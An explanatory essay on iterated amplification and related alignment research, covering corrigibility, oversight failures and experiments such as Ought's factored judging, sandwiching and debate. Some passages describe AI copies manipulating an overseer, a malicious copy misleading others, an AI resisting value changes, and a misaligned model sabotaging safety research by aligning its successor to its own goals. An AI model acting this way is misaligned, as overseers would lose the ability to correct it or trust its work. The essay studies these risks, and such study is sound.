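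Whether this matters depends on the claims. Taylor calls a task a learning problem if somebody could score the answer with less than about two weeks of work. Many claims with short proofs pass this test, but a conjecture that stays open for a century doesn't. For such a conjecture, the developer has to trust that the network's record on easier claims carries over. People seem able to generalize in this way, since scientists predict things about distant galaxies that nobody can check directly. Taylor infers that some simple rules of reasoning work even without feedback, and says Christiano mostly agrees.

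She doubts that it is safe to find such rules by brute force. A brute-force search might look for a short program that reads data from the internet and produces a policy that does well on many test tasks. One such program simulates the physics of another universe until a civilisation there finds a terminal connected to ours, then returns whatever that civilisation writes. The civilisation's members could pass every test and then use the policy for their own ends. The example is far-fetched, but it shows how a search that checks only performance can select a reasoner with its own goals.

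Iterated amplification would treat an open conjecture like any other hard question. The overseer asks copies of X whether the conjecture holds in small cases, what else would follow from it, and how similar claims have turned out. The overseer then estimates the probability that it is true, and X learns to predict that estimate. This provides a training signal even when nobody has a proof. But the overseer can't say exactly how they weigh the evidence, so part of what we don't understand is now the human's reasoning rather than the network's. That is an improvement if people judge evidence well, and still do so when many of them each see only a small piece.

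| | Iterated amplification | Agent foundations | Selection theorems and agent structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | A training process built around a human | Ideal reasoning by an agent inside its world | Systems that evolution or training produces |
| Main assumptions | People can split hard questions; machine learning supplies the ability | Good reasoning has simple principles, and people can find them in time | Selection for performance forces a common structure |
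| Product | A trained model | Definitions, theorems and idealised algorithms | Theorems that link performance to structure |
| Typical failure | The model does well in training for reasons nobody understands | The theory fits no system that anyone can afford to build | Real systems don't meet the theorems' conditions |

### One good design or any design

Taylor thought that if Christiano's approach fails, the likely reason is that it tries to do too much. Finding a single good AI design may be far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into competitive aligned ones. Rice and Manheim draw the same distinction within agency research. Let $P(x)$ mean that people understand the AI system $x$ well enough to predict how it will act. To build one AI from a precise theory, people need

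$$\exists x\; P(x),$$

whereas a theory that predicts whatever AI somebody else happens to build needs

$$\forall x\; P(x).$$

The objection therefore supports only agency research that aims to design an agent. A theory for predicting what any trained network will do has to cover just as many systems as Christiano's method and also explain how they work.

A single good design also has to keep up with the AI that other people build. Christiano raised this in his replies to *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of the loop. He could see agent foundations solving the hard problems if its researchers planned to do without large-scale machine learning, but he called that a very serious handicap. He didn't think it was obvious whether it was more promising to try to prove that P ≠ NP (one of the most famous open problems in mathematics) or to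 try to beat Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning.

Otherwise, he thought that working on agent foundations topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". His own approach needed a better understanding of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and a way to tell that a system was optimised for its task and nothing else. He expected any other approach to need these too, and didn't think that work on those topics would make them much easier to achieve. He agreed that progress on agent foundations should be possible and would help a little, but said nobody had tried to solve the key difficulties directly for long enough to give up on doing so.

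His argument is strongest against work meant to supply a design. It is weaker against work on agent structure, which is directly relevant to one of the difficulties he lists, namely telling whether a trained model is optimising for something nobody asked for.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side, for two reasons. First, he thinks nobody knows how humans make philosophical progress, and that without experiments or proofs to check them, people's views tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. An AI that relies on people to work out their own values would therefore have to give them a great deal of protection and correction. He expected learning how to do this to take decades, even after someone found a promising approach.

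His second reason was that an AI serving complicated human values is harder to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. An attacker could also manipulate a human at the centre of the system. He thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, but would take much longer to build than unaligned ones. He also doubted Christiano's fallback, which is to find a fundamental obstacle and use it to persuade developers to coordinate, because an obstacle to aligning one kind of AI would not be evidence about the many other kinds.

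Taylor tested the first of these doubts by imagining an AI that keeps some people safe in a sealed enclosure, gathers as much power as it can, and after a hundred years asks them what to do next. Taylor asked whether anyone would have to solve philosophy to build this AI. Dai replied that the enclosure would be an obvious target, and that it would be hard even to define "secure" against a century of inventions nobody can foresee. Christiano answered that the AI would only have to understand security and what it means for people to stay in control, which is much less than understanding all of philosophy. Soares said MIRI no longer planned to have its first powerful AI work out human values. It wanted the least powerful AI that could stabilise the world, so that there would be more time to solve the remaining problems.

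These differences stem from a disagreement about what evidence people need that an AI is safe. A commenter told Taylor that the choice between messy and principled AI was a false one, because in either case people need a mathematical theory of what an aligned AGI is, and at least a well-supported conjecture that theirs is one. Christiano disagreed, saying that if the only reason to expect a system to be intelligent is that it imitates an intelligent person, people might have no reason to fear it, even without any new theory. Someone who accepts Christiano's standard can work on iterated amplification now, while the commenter's standard would first require something like agent foundations, whatever method eventually trains the AI.

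### How the two could work together

Christiano also thinks theory could contribute directly to iterated amplification. If researchers found an algorithm that reasons well and safely but takes exponentially long to run, it could serve as the overseer, and the loop would train a fast model to approximate it. He put the chance of this version at about 50% if iterated amplification works at all.

The 2018 experiments are a small precedent for replacing the human with hard-coded algorithms. Those algorithms solved only narrow puzzles, though, and a theory of good reasoning would have to supply an algorithm for every task.

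Dai asked why anyone would need iterated amplification for this when there might be a better way to approximate that particular algorithm. Christiano answered that the result has to compete with deep reinforcement learning, so the approximation has to get its power from the same source. He knew of no other proposal that does this.

Christiano didn't think MIRI was looking for the right algorithm. He thought the algorithm shouldn't have answers built in about decision theory or how to learn about a world it is part of. It should be able to leave such questions open, think about how to approach them, and defer to people. He wanted a "core" of reasoning that gets more competent as the loop amplifies it and never starts optimising against its operators. It needn't be good at understanding people at first, as long as it improves. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected this view of what theory should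 provide, but Christiano said he would support MIRI's work much more if he thought it was making the best possible progress towards such an algorithm.

Taylor had reached a similar conclusion. She hoped that theorists could find slow algorithms for discovering simple rules of reasoning, and that something like ALBA could then distil them into a competitive system. Dai saw a practical obstacle, because MIRI's plan, as he understood it, was to overtake mainstream AI, and a method that at best keeps pace would not help it do that.

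MIRI's work also went beyond theory. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research areas for systems that learn, including how to specify the right objective and how to avoid side effects when the objective is slightly wrong. Work in any of these areas could make iterated amplification safer without a complete theory of agents.

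Agency research could also help after training. A developer who has run the loop has a model whose answers match the overseer's, but doesn't know whether the model contains a planner with its own goals. If Altair's theorem were true and gave usable numbers, the developer could use the model's size, running time and performance to calculate a lower limit on how agent-like it is. The developer could then see when to look for goals in the model, though not what those goals are.

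## Does alignment survive repeated amplification and distillation?

The case that iterated amplification produces an aligned system is an argument by induction, in which a first case holds and each case guarantees the next. If $X_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, the argument has three steps:

1. The first model, $X_1$, is aligned.
2. If $X_n$ is aligned, so is $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$, the human working with copies of it.
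3. If $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ is aligned, so is $X_{n+1}$, the model that learns from it.

If all three hold, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. Christiano says the third step holds only if the amplified system is smart enough, compared with the model it trains, to judge that model's work. The loop is meant to meet this condition because each new model is stronger than the last but weaker than the team that trains it. The human is the real starting point, since a random model contributes nothing to the first round.

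### What has to carry over

The second step looks hopeless if "aligned" means having exactly the right values. If a person delegates to an assistant, who delegates to another, and so on a hundred times, the last assistant will probably misunderstand what the first person wanted. Christiano therefore wants the loop to preserve corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it is inclined to let its operators correct it and to help them do so, for example by asking when it is unsure and not resisting when they switch it off.

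Christiano gives two reasons to expect this property to last. It should be easy to learn, because a system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would object to being deceived or killed. It should also repair itself, because an agent that wants its operators to stay in control will want to find and fix any way it fails to keep them there. He compares this to a broad basin, where a ball that starts anywhere on the slope rolls towards the middle. Training therefore doesn't have to hit a precise target.

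A space probe that gets software updates by radio shows how such a basin works and where it ends. Engineers can change the probe's programming language many times and still correct it, but they can't correct anything after an update that breaks the radio receiver.

Critics doubt that the self-repair would work. The system would have to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to notice when it was drifting, while training kept changing it. Yudkowsky thinks deference is unnatural for a mind, and compares it to believing that 51 is a prime number. A superintelligence with this one fixed error could probably exist, but the rest of its reasoning would keep conflicting with the error, and training on human-labelled examples would be unlikely to produce such a mind.

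The comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* discuss an analogy with evolution, which didn't give humans the goal it selected them for. Christiano replied that evolution involved no deliberate effort to instill that goal, whereas developers can train a model on cases where the intended goal and its rivals call for different behavior, and can use an overseer nearly as smart as the model. He also thought that training for corrigibility is more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about some complicated thing, and he saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

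Two recent papers formalize corrigibility mathematically. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by blocking a change to its goals. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block the change without penalty, and it receives that amount for accepting the change. For example, an agent that expects 10 points from keeping its old goal gets 10 points for accepting a new one. In an extended version, any new agents that the agent creates are also corrigible, which is the property the induction requires. The paper tests the idea in two gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

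Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* studies the off-switch game, in which an agent can let a person turn it off or stop them. Nayebi's agent weights deferring to people and keeping the switch available so heavily that no gain on its task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round and extends the guarantees to games with many steps.

Both results concern agents that a designer has given corrigible goals. In iterated amplification, X must instead learn corrigibility from the overseer's answers. This works only if the overseer also behaves corrigibly. An overseer who uses the position to spread their own beliefs will train a model that does the same.

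### How errors add up

Even well-meaning models make mistakes, and a tree of questions can multiply them. Suppose every answer needs two correct subanswers, as in the permutation example, and each round adds a 1% chance of error. The accuracy $a_n$ after round $n$ is then

$$a_1 = 0.99, \qquad a_n = 0.99 \times a_{n-1}^2 = 0.99^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

The exponent is the number of consultations in the tree.

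| Round | Consultations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 7 | 93.2% |
| 4 | 15 | 86.0% |
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the final answer. Many real questions can still be answered correctly despite some errors. A slightly wrong estimate of construction costs may not change which transit plan looks better, and an overseer can notice when two subanswers conflict.

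A model can also give a wrong answer and still be aligned. Christiano expects imperfect imitations to make many mistakes, and wants to design the system so that being much less intelligent doesn't turn them against their operators. The arithmetic is more worrying for incorrigible behaviour, since a single copy that tries to mislead the overseer might corrupt the result of the whole tree.

Alignment can be lost whether the rounds are large or small. If each round is a big jump in ability, the old model may be too weak to check the new one. Smaller jumps require more rounds, and each round is another chance to lose alignment. If alignment has a 99.9% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds, but only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

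### Voting among copies

Engineers who need reliable results from unreliable computers often run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the majority fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 1\%$ this is about 0.03%. Having three copies vote at each of the 31 consultations in the five-round tree would raise the accuracy of the final answer from 73% to about 99%, but would triple the work.

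Christiano proposed a version of this for AI systems in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. Hard questions often have many good answers, so three honest copies may give three different ones, leaving no majority. The copies therefore discuss the question first, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy is malicious, the other two only need to recognise good proposals somewhat better than chance to lower the failure rate.

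Copies can't always lower their failure rate by comparing answers. Christiano imagines copies that pick at random from a hundred answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other at all, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

Long projects are even harder, because if three copies have three different plans and the first move of one plan wins the vote, the other two copies may not know how to continue. The copies need to write a shared plan that any of them could carry out. They also have to be about equally capable, because a malicious copy that is much smarter than the others could steer them towards mistakes too subtle for them to notice.

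All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so reliability costs some ability. Suppose one round of ordinary amplification gains 5 units of ability but makes failures ten times as common, while one round of reliability amplification loses 4 units but makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two ordinary rounds followed by one reliability round gain $5 + 5 - 4 = 6$ units and leave the failure rate where it was. In general, if the ordinary round gains $\Delta'$ and multiplies failures by $R'$, and the reliability round loses $\Delta$ and divides failures by $R$, the combination makes progress when

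$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

Christiano considered this condition quite plausible but not certain.

### Why copies fail together

The figure of 0.03% depends on the copies failing independently, but copies of one model don't. They learned the same things from the same data, so they have the same blind spots. If they see the same question and their answers involve no randomness, all three answers will be identical and voting won't reduce the error rate.

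In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself to distinguish two kinds of failure. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. Two copies would rarely feel this urge at once, so the others could stop the one that did, and the group might want to destroy the world on only one day in a billion. But some situations could affect many copies at once, such as reading an argument that would corrupt anyone who thinks like him.

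Even a small overlap in the copies' failures makes voting less reliable. Suppose a copy fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of these failures come from questions that mislead every copy. A majority of three then fails about $0.1\% + 3 \times (0.9\%)^2 \approx 0.12\%$ of the time, four times as often as if the copies were independent. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%. Voting has worked well in easier conditions. The unsigned notes *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* report a million-step run without errors on a task where a program could verify each step.

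Christiano proposes security amplification as a remedy for shared failures. Each copy sees only a small amount of information, which leaves fewer inputs that could corrupt it and lets developers search for the dangerous ones. This restriction also makes the copies less capable. For example, a copy that sees a few words at a time can't translate as well as a human who reads the whole text, so the system might have to learn to consult translators safely instead.

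One commenter doubted that giving each copy only small inputs would protect the whole system. A large group of copies passing notes can carry out any computation, so a malicious document could act as a program that the group runs without any member recognising it. Showing each copy less may also make the attack harder for the group to notice.

### The wanted behaviour and nothing else

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique also challenges the third step, in which a new model learns from the amplified system. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test whether it does anything else, such as varying the current in the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Training can check that a system does X, but the developer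 wants a system optimised for X alone.

Perfect imitation would avoid the problem, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky was excited about Christiano's approach for this reason. Christiano replied that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that he doesn't rely on it. He would first give a smarter overseer some insight into the weaker model's thinking, so that the overseer can recognise when an action has a harmful side effect. He calls this informed oversight. He would then look for situations where the model is especially likely to behave badly, or for a proof or explanation of why it won't. He regards both as hard problems, and said he would consider his approach largely doomed if either turned out to be impossible.

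In a related discussion, Christiano asked for guarantees that each model performs well on average and never works against its operators on any input. A commenter pointed out that these are not enough for the induction, because an amplified system could satisfy both and judge most possible successors well, yet still fail to detect that the one it was actually training was incorrigible.

Christiano's answer was to devote about half of the overseer's training to finding inputs on which the current successor behaves badly. The overseer repeats this task many times, so it only needs to do it well on average. If it does the task badly 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are useless, which is very different from the successor misbehaving on 10% of inputs. If the tests are independent, the chance that five in a row are useless is one in 100,000.

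But the same overseer runs every test, so the tests share blind spots, as votes do. If the overseer can't come up with a kind of failure, repeating the search won't help. ARC's newer plan works from the model's internal structure and is meant to remove the need to wait for a failure to turn up.

### Imitations that are nearly right

Yudkowsky thinks the speed at which small imitation errors destroy alignment depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano, except that it is five IQ points less intelligent, is probably still safe. If the only guarantee is that people can't tell a copy from a human, the copy could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

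He also thinks faithful imitation is harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. This is a problem for Christiano because a model that imitates people very well would already be capable enough to be dangerous, while a weaker model might imitate them too badly to inherit their good intentions.

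Christiano agreed that exact imitation is too much to expect. He wants imperfect copies whose errors make them less competent but don't give them harmful aims. His answer is coherent, but it depends on solving informed oversight and worst-case reliability, the same two unsolved problems as before.

The two men had earlier discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, developers would ask a real person and downgrade the predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky worked out how long it might take to catch a dishonest one. Suppose a tree of people sends a quadrillion messages, and corrupting a billion of them is enough to change the result. The dishonest predictor then has to move only one millionth of its probability to false messages. Each honest message that developers check lowers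 its odds by one part in a million, so a million checks lower them to

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

of their starting value. It takes seven million checks to reach about one in a thousand. If each check is a day of someone's thinking, that is some 19,000 years of human thought.

Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about large groups of predictors, and preferred checking a model's behaviour or making its thinking transparent. He also agreed that running a million predictors would be far too slow. Yudkowsky would have considered a method that made the AI 20 times slower, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail.

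### Insights that nobody in the tree has

Yudkowsky's other main challenge is to the second step. He imagines a tree of people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks whether such a tree could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose it because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would help somebody who hasn't learned calculus understand it well enough to use it.

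He could see how the people might manage it by acting as the parts of a computer that runs a program none of them understands. But then their good intentions would have no effect on what the program does. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. If the room ordered food from a restaurant, the man couldn't make it order what he likes. Similarly, people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil.

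Christiano agreed that aligned people can carry out an unaligned computation. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wants to start with weak agents that do none of these and combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. This argument doesn't assume that a system made of good parts is good. He said the real disagreement was about whether people can split thinking into pieces. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment. Harder tasks, such as inventing a new algorithm, were far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

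Security amplification makes Yudkowsky's challenge harder to answer. Giving each copy less information makes the copy harder to corrupt, but also makes it less likely that any copy understands what the whole tree is doing. If understanding a problem requires one mind to consider many pieces at once, the developer can't have both that understanding and the protection against corruption.

Yudkowsky also doubted that more steps always help. A Go-playing network might improve when it runs for longer, but only up to some limit, and repeatedly copying its later states into new networks would not get it past that limit. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He expected this to be enough because he thought people would eventually reach good answers to the questions that matter.

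### Aligned on which tasks, and with how much power?

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected to the whole idea of preserving alignment in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). He argued that nearly every system, including a human being, is aligned only in some circumstances and at some levels of power. For example, a spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages, and an AI that only answers questions may be aligned as long as it stays contained.

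Let $T_n$ be the tasks that $X_n$ attempts and $P_n$ the policies it can choose from. Armstrong agrees that some process could probably ensure that if $X_n$ is aligned on $T_n$ using $P_n$, then $X_{n+1}$ is too. But $X_{n+1}$ will attempt the larger set of tasks $T_{n+1}$ with the larger set of policies $P_{n+1}$, and its predecessor's good behaviour is no evidence about those. Suppose each model uses ten times as much electricity as the last, starting from one watt. Nobody would notice a problem in the first few rounds, but after ten rounds the model would use ten gigawatts, about the output of ten nuclear reactors.

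Armstrong also worries about the overseer's dependence on the models. An overseer making hugely important decisions has to rely on copies of X to summarise the facts and predict the results, and the copies can push the overseer towards almost any choice without saying anything false. This can happen even if the copies don't intend it. If the overseer asks several copies for a plan and accepts the first one that looks good, distillation trains the next model to win approval quickly. After a few rounds, the models may have become very good at manipulating the overseer.

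Wei Dai replied that Cotra's summary, on which Armstrong had mainly relied, doesn't mention Christiano's idea of corrigibility. If each model tries to be helpful and to keep the user in control, it doesn't need to know in advance what people want in every new situation, because it can ask. An AI with slightly wrong values might resist having them changed, but a corrigible AI would probably resist only if the error were larger. Dai added that this advantage may well be illusory.

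In September 2018, after discussing the induction with Christiano, Armstrong reported a more exact definition of the alignment that has to carry over. An aligned model takes no unaligned actions and judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the next model. Alignment in this sense carries through every round, but the difficulty moves to the beginning, because the human has to produce a first model that will judge well at levels of power nobody has seen. Armstrong expected that any such property would probably fail to carry over, be too narrow to make the final system safe, or already contain everything people value, in which case the loop would add nothing. A commenter suggested another possibility, in which a system that wants to help, knows that it doesn't know how, and keeps asking people goes through many useful rounds before it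 learns what they value.

### The claim that the induction already works

In late 2025, an online debate about the difficulty of alignment revived the argument with current language models as evidence. One participant claimed that an aligned model $N$ can help align model $N+1$, which is less capable than model $N$ for most of its training. The participant argued that developers can therefore instil good values early and preserve them as the new model overtakes the old one. The participant cited Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, as evidence for the base case, and an experiment in which people used AI help to supervise a stronger model as evidence for the inductive step.

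This evidence bears on only part of Christiano's argument. Developers didn't train these models through repeated amplification and distillation, and good behaviour in a model that people can still check doesn't answer Armstrong's objection. An Anthropic researcher who took part in the debate agreed that current models were quite well aligned and that using each model to align the next was the main plan. He gave the plan a reasonable chance of success, but said that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. He also expected the plan to get harder, because exponential progress widens the gap between each model and the next.

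Another participant disputed the last point because whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. On rating systems like the one used in chess, AI models have improved at a fairly steady rate. A 400-point lead on such a scale gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one at any skill level, so equal steps mean each new model beats the old one about equally often. But the induction depends on whether the old model can recognise what is wrong with the new one, which a score for winning comparisons doesn't measure.

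The Anthropic researcher was most worried that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research. If developers used such a model to train its successor, it could align the successor with its own goals instead of the developers', without needing to seize power itself. Bad intentions would then carry over from one model to the next through the same induction that is supposed to preserve good ones.

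## What have experiments shown?

A full test of iterated amplification needs people who split real questions into smaller ones, a model that learns from the combined answers, many repetitions of both steps, and a way to check the final answers. Because the scheme is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, researchers have to test it on questions with known answers and keep those answers out of the training. The best-known experiments each leave out at least one part of this test, and several train no model.

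### The full loop, with a program as overseer

Christiano and colleagues ran the complete loop of amplification and distillation in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can generate and check. A hard-coded program served as the overseer. The model being trained received a list of facts, such as the links in a network, and learned to answer questions about them.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to the overseer |
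|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable that is defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |

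The puzzles started at size 8 and grew to size 64. The training program made them harder whenever X matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, so even the timing of these increases didn't depend on the true answers. Christiano and colleagues used the true answers only to measure X's accuracy and to train a second model for comparison.

The permutation task has a simple rule for splitting each question, but in the shortest-path task the overseer has no rule that finds the route. To choose the first step from $x$ towards $y$, the overseer asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour of $x$. It then asks X how far each candidate is from $y$ and returns the closer one. An untrained X gives useless suggestions, but the overseer can always look up whether two points are directly linked. X therefore learns to recognise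 distances of one, which lets the overseer pick good steps from points two links away from $y$, then three.

X learned all five tasks, at worst a little more slowly than the comparison model, and used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The overseer handled at most 24,000 calls, hundreds of times fewer, because H′ produced the rest of the training data. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, since H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. Such models are now common, so realistic tasks would probably need fewer calls than they expected.

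The results show that a model trained in the loop can learn complicated tasks without correct answers from outside. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because a program did the splitting, the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions or whether a model could learn the messier splits people would produce. The puzzles also give a model no opportunity to act on good or bad motives, so they test whether the loop builds ability but don't test alignment.

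### People who each see one step

Ought, a research organisation, studied the human part of the approach without machine learning. It focused on factored cognition, the idea that a group can think through a hard problem while each member sees only a small piece of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested this idea on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert at Ought read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, usually with about three subclaims, each supported by short quotes. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated every step, and an argument passed only if the judges accepted all its steps.

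Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The 69% depends on cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the data, and two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. A simpler version, with quotes but no subclaims, reached 65%, and Ought couldn't show that adding subclaims made a difference.

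Many errors came from context that no judge could see. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their immaturity as adults. The reviewer made clear elsewhere that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit this scattered evidence into a 200-character quote.

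Ought hoped that larger trees would help, and mentioned trees five levels deep. But a claim is accepted only if every step passes, so larger trees need more accurate judges. If the judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, a true claim with four steps passes $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time. A five-level tree with three subclaims at each split has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ steps, and a true claim would pass about three times in a million. To accept half of the true claims with a tree this size, the judges could wrongly reject only about 0.6% of sound steps.

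This experiment tested only amplification, with experts who had read the reviews as the outside check. The task was easier than an overseer's job because the experts had already split the claims, but harder because Ought's judges had to work with the text in front of them. In the 2018 scheme, H can read a subanswer and ask for more. The weak results are therefore a reason to doubt that people can work well from fixed pieces of text, but less of a reason to doubt an overseer who can ask follow-up questions.

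### People with a language model's help

A year later, OpenAI used a trained model in the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model summarises short sections of a book, then summarises those summaries, and continues until a single summary covers the whole book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as a test of alignment techniques for work that people find hard or slow to evaluate.

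The people who trained the model wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts without reading the whole books. KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), a repost of OpenAI's announcement, explains that these people could use the model's chapter summaries when judging a summary of the book. This is amplification with real people and a real model, because the model's earlier output helps the overseer judge its later output.

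The summaries were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. A separate model that read the summaries did well on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts. Both evaluations gave Wu and colleagues a check from outside the training process.

The book-summarising experiment leaves out two parts of iterated amplification. The trained model still works through the book section by section each time, because nobody distilled the whole tree into a model that summarises a novel in one call. The task is also split according to the book's own order, so the overseer doesn't have to find useful subquestions. This fixed split can lose information. If a passing remark in chapter two turns out to identify the murderer in chapter thirty, the summary of chapter two will probably leave it out, and no later step can put it back.

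Researchers also wanted a general way to test such methods before AI systems outperform everyone. In 2021 Cotra proposed an experiment now called sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. The participants therefore face the same problem as a future overseer, but the researchers can still find out what went wrong.

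In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but couldn't train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from many subjects, up to professional level. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, though the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

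Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions. With the assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. These figures exclude one participant from each task who did unusually well unaided. On the exam questions, that participant scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four. On the reading task, the scores were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion leaves only four people per task.

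The experiment supports amplification's main assumption, that a person working with a model can do better than the model alone. It covered a single round and did not train a model on the improved answers. The answer keys also can't show whether the participants would have matched real experts. The 10-point gain came from using a 2022 assistant that made frequent mistakes, and people have less to add when an assistant already gets nearly everything right.

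### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate experiments exposed a more basic difficulty. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people acted as the debaters and the judge. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

At first, dishonest debaters could win by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To deal with ambiguity, for instance, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't pick whichever meaning has since become convenient.

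Even after all of these changes, a dishonest debater could still split a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side knew which ones were wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself, because it has none below some value $m$ and none above $m$. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the two statements is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

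In the ring example, the opponent could always pick out a false claim about a sixth or third power. If the opponent has to guess, debate loses most of its advantage. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 random steps finds the flaw 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. One honest argument contained about 30 statements when less than half of it had been written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater.

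This undercut the hope that debate could settle every problem in PSPACE, which had depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class called MA. MA is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins, and it corresponds to arguments that a debater could write out in full.

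They think the problem may limit iterated amplification as well. An overseer could choose subquestions that X can't answer correctly. X would return answers anyway, and the overseer might not notice anything wrong without opening up the whole tree. This could happen without a dishonest player. The evidence comes from people arguing about questions with known answers, and no model was trained, so it shows that the tactic exists but not how often a trained model would learn it.

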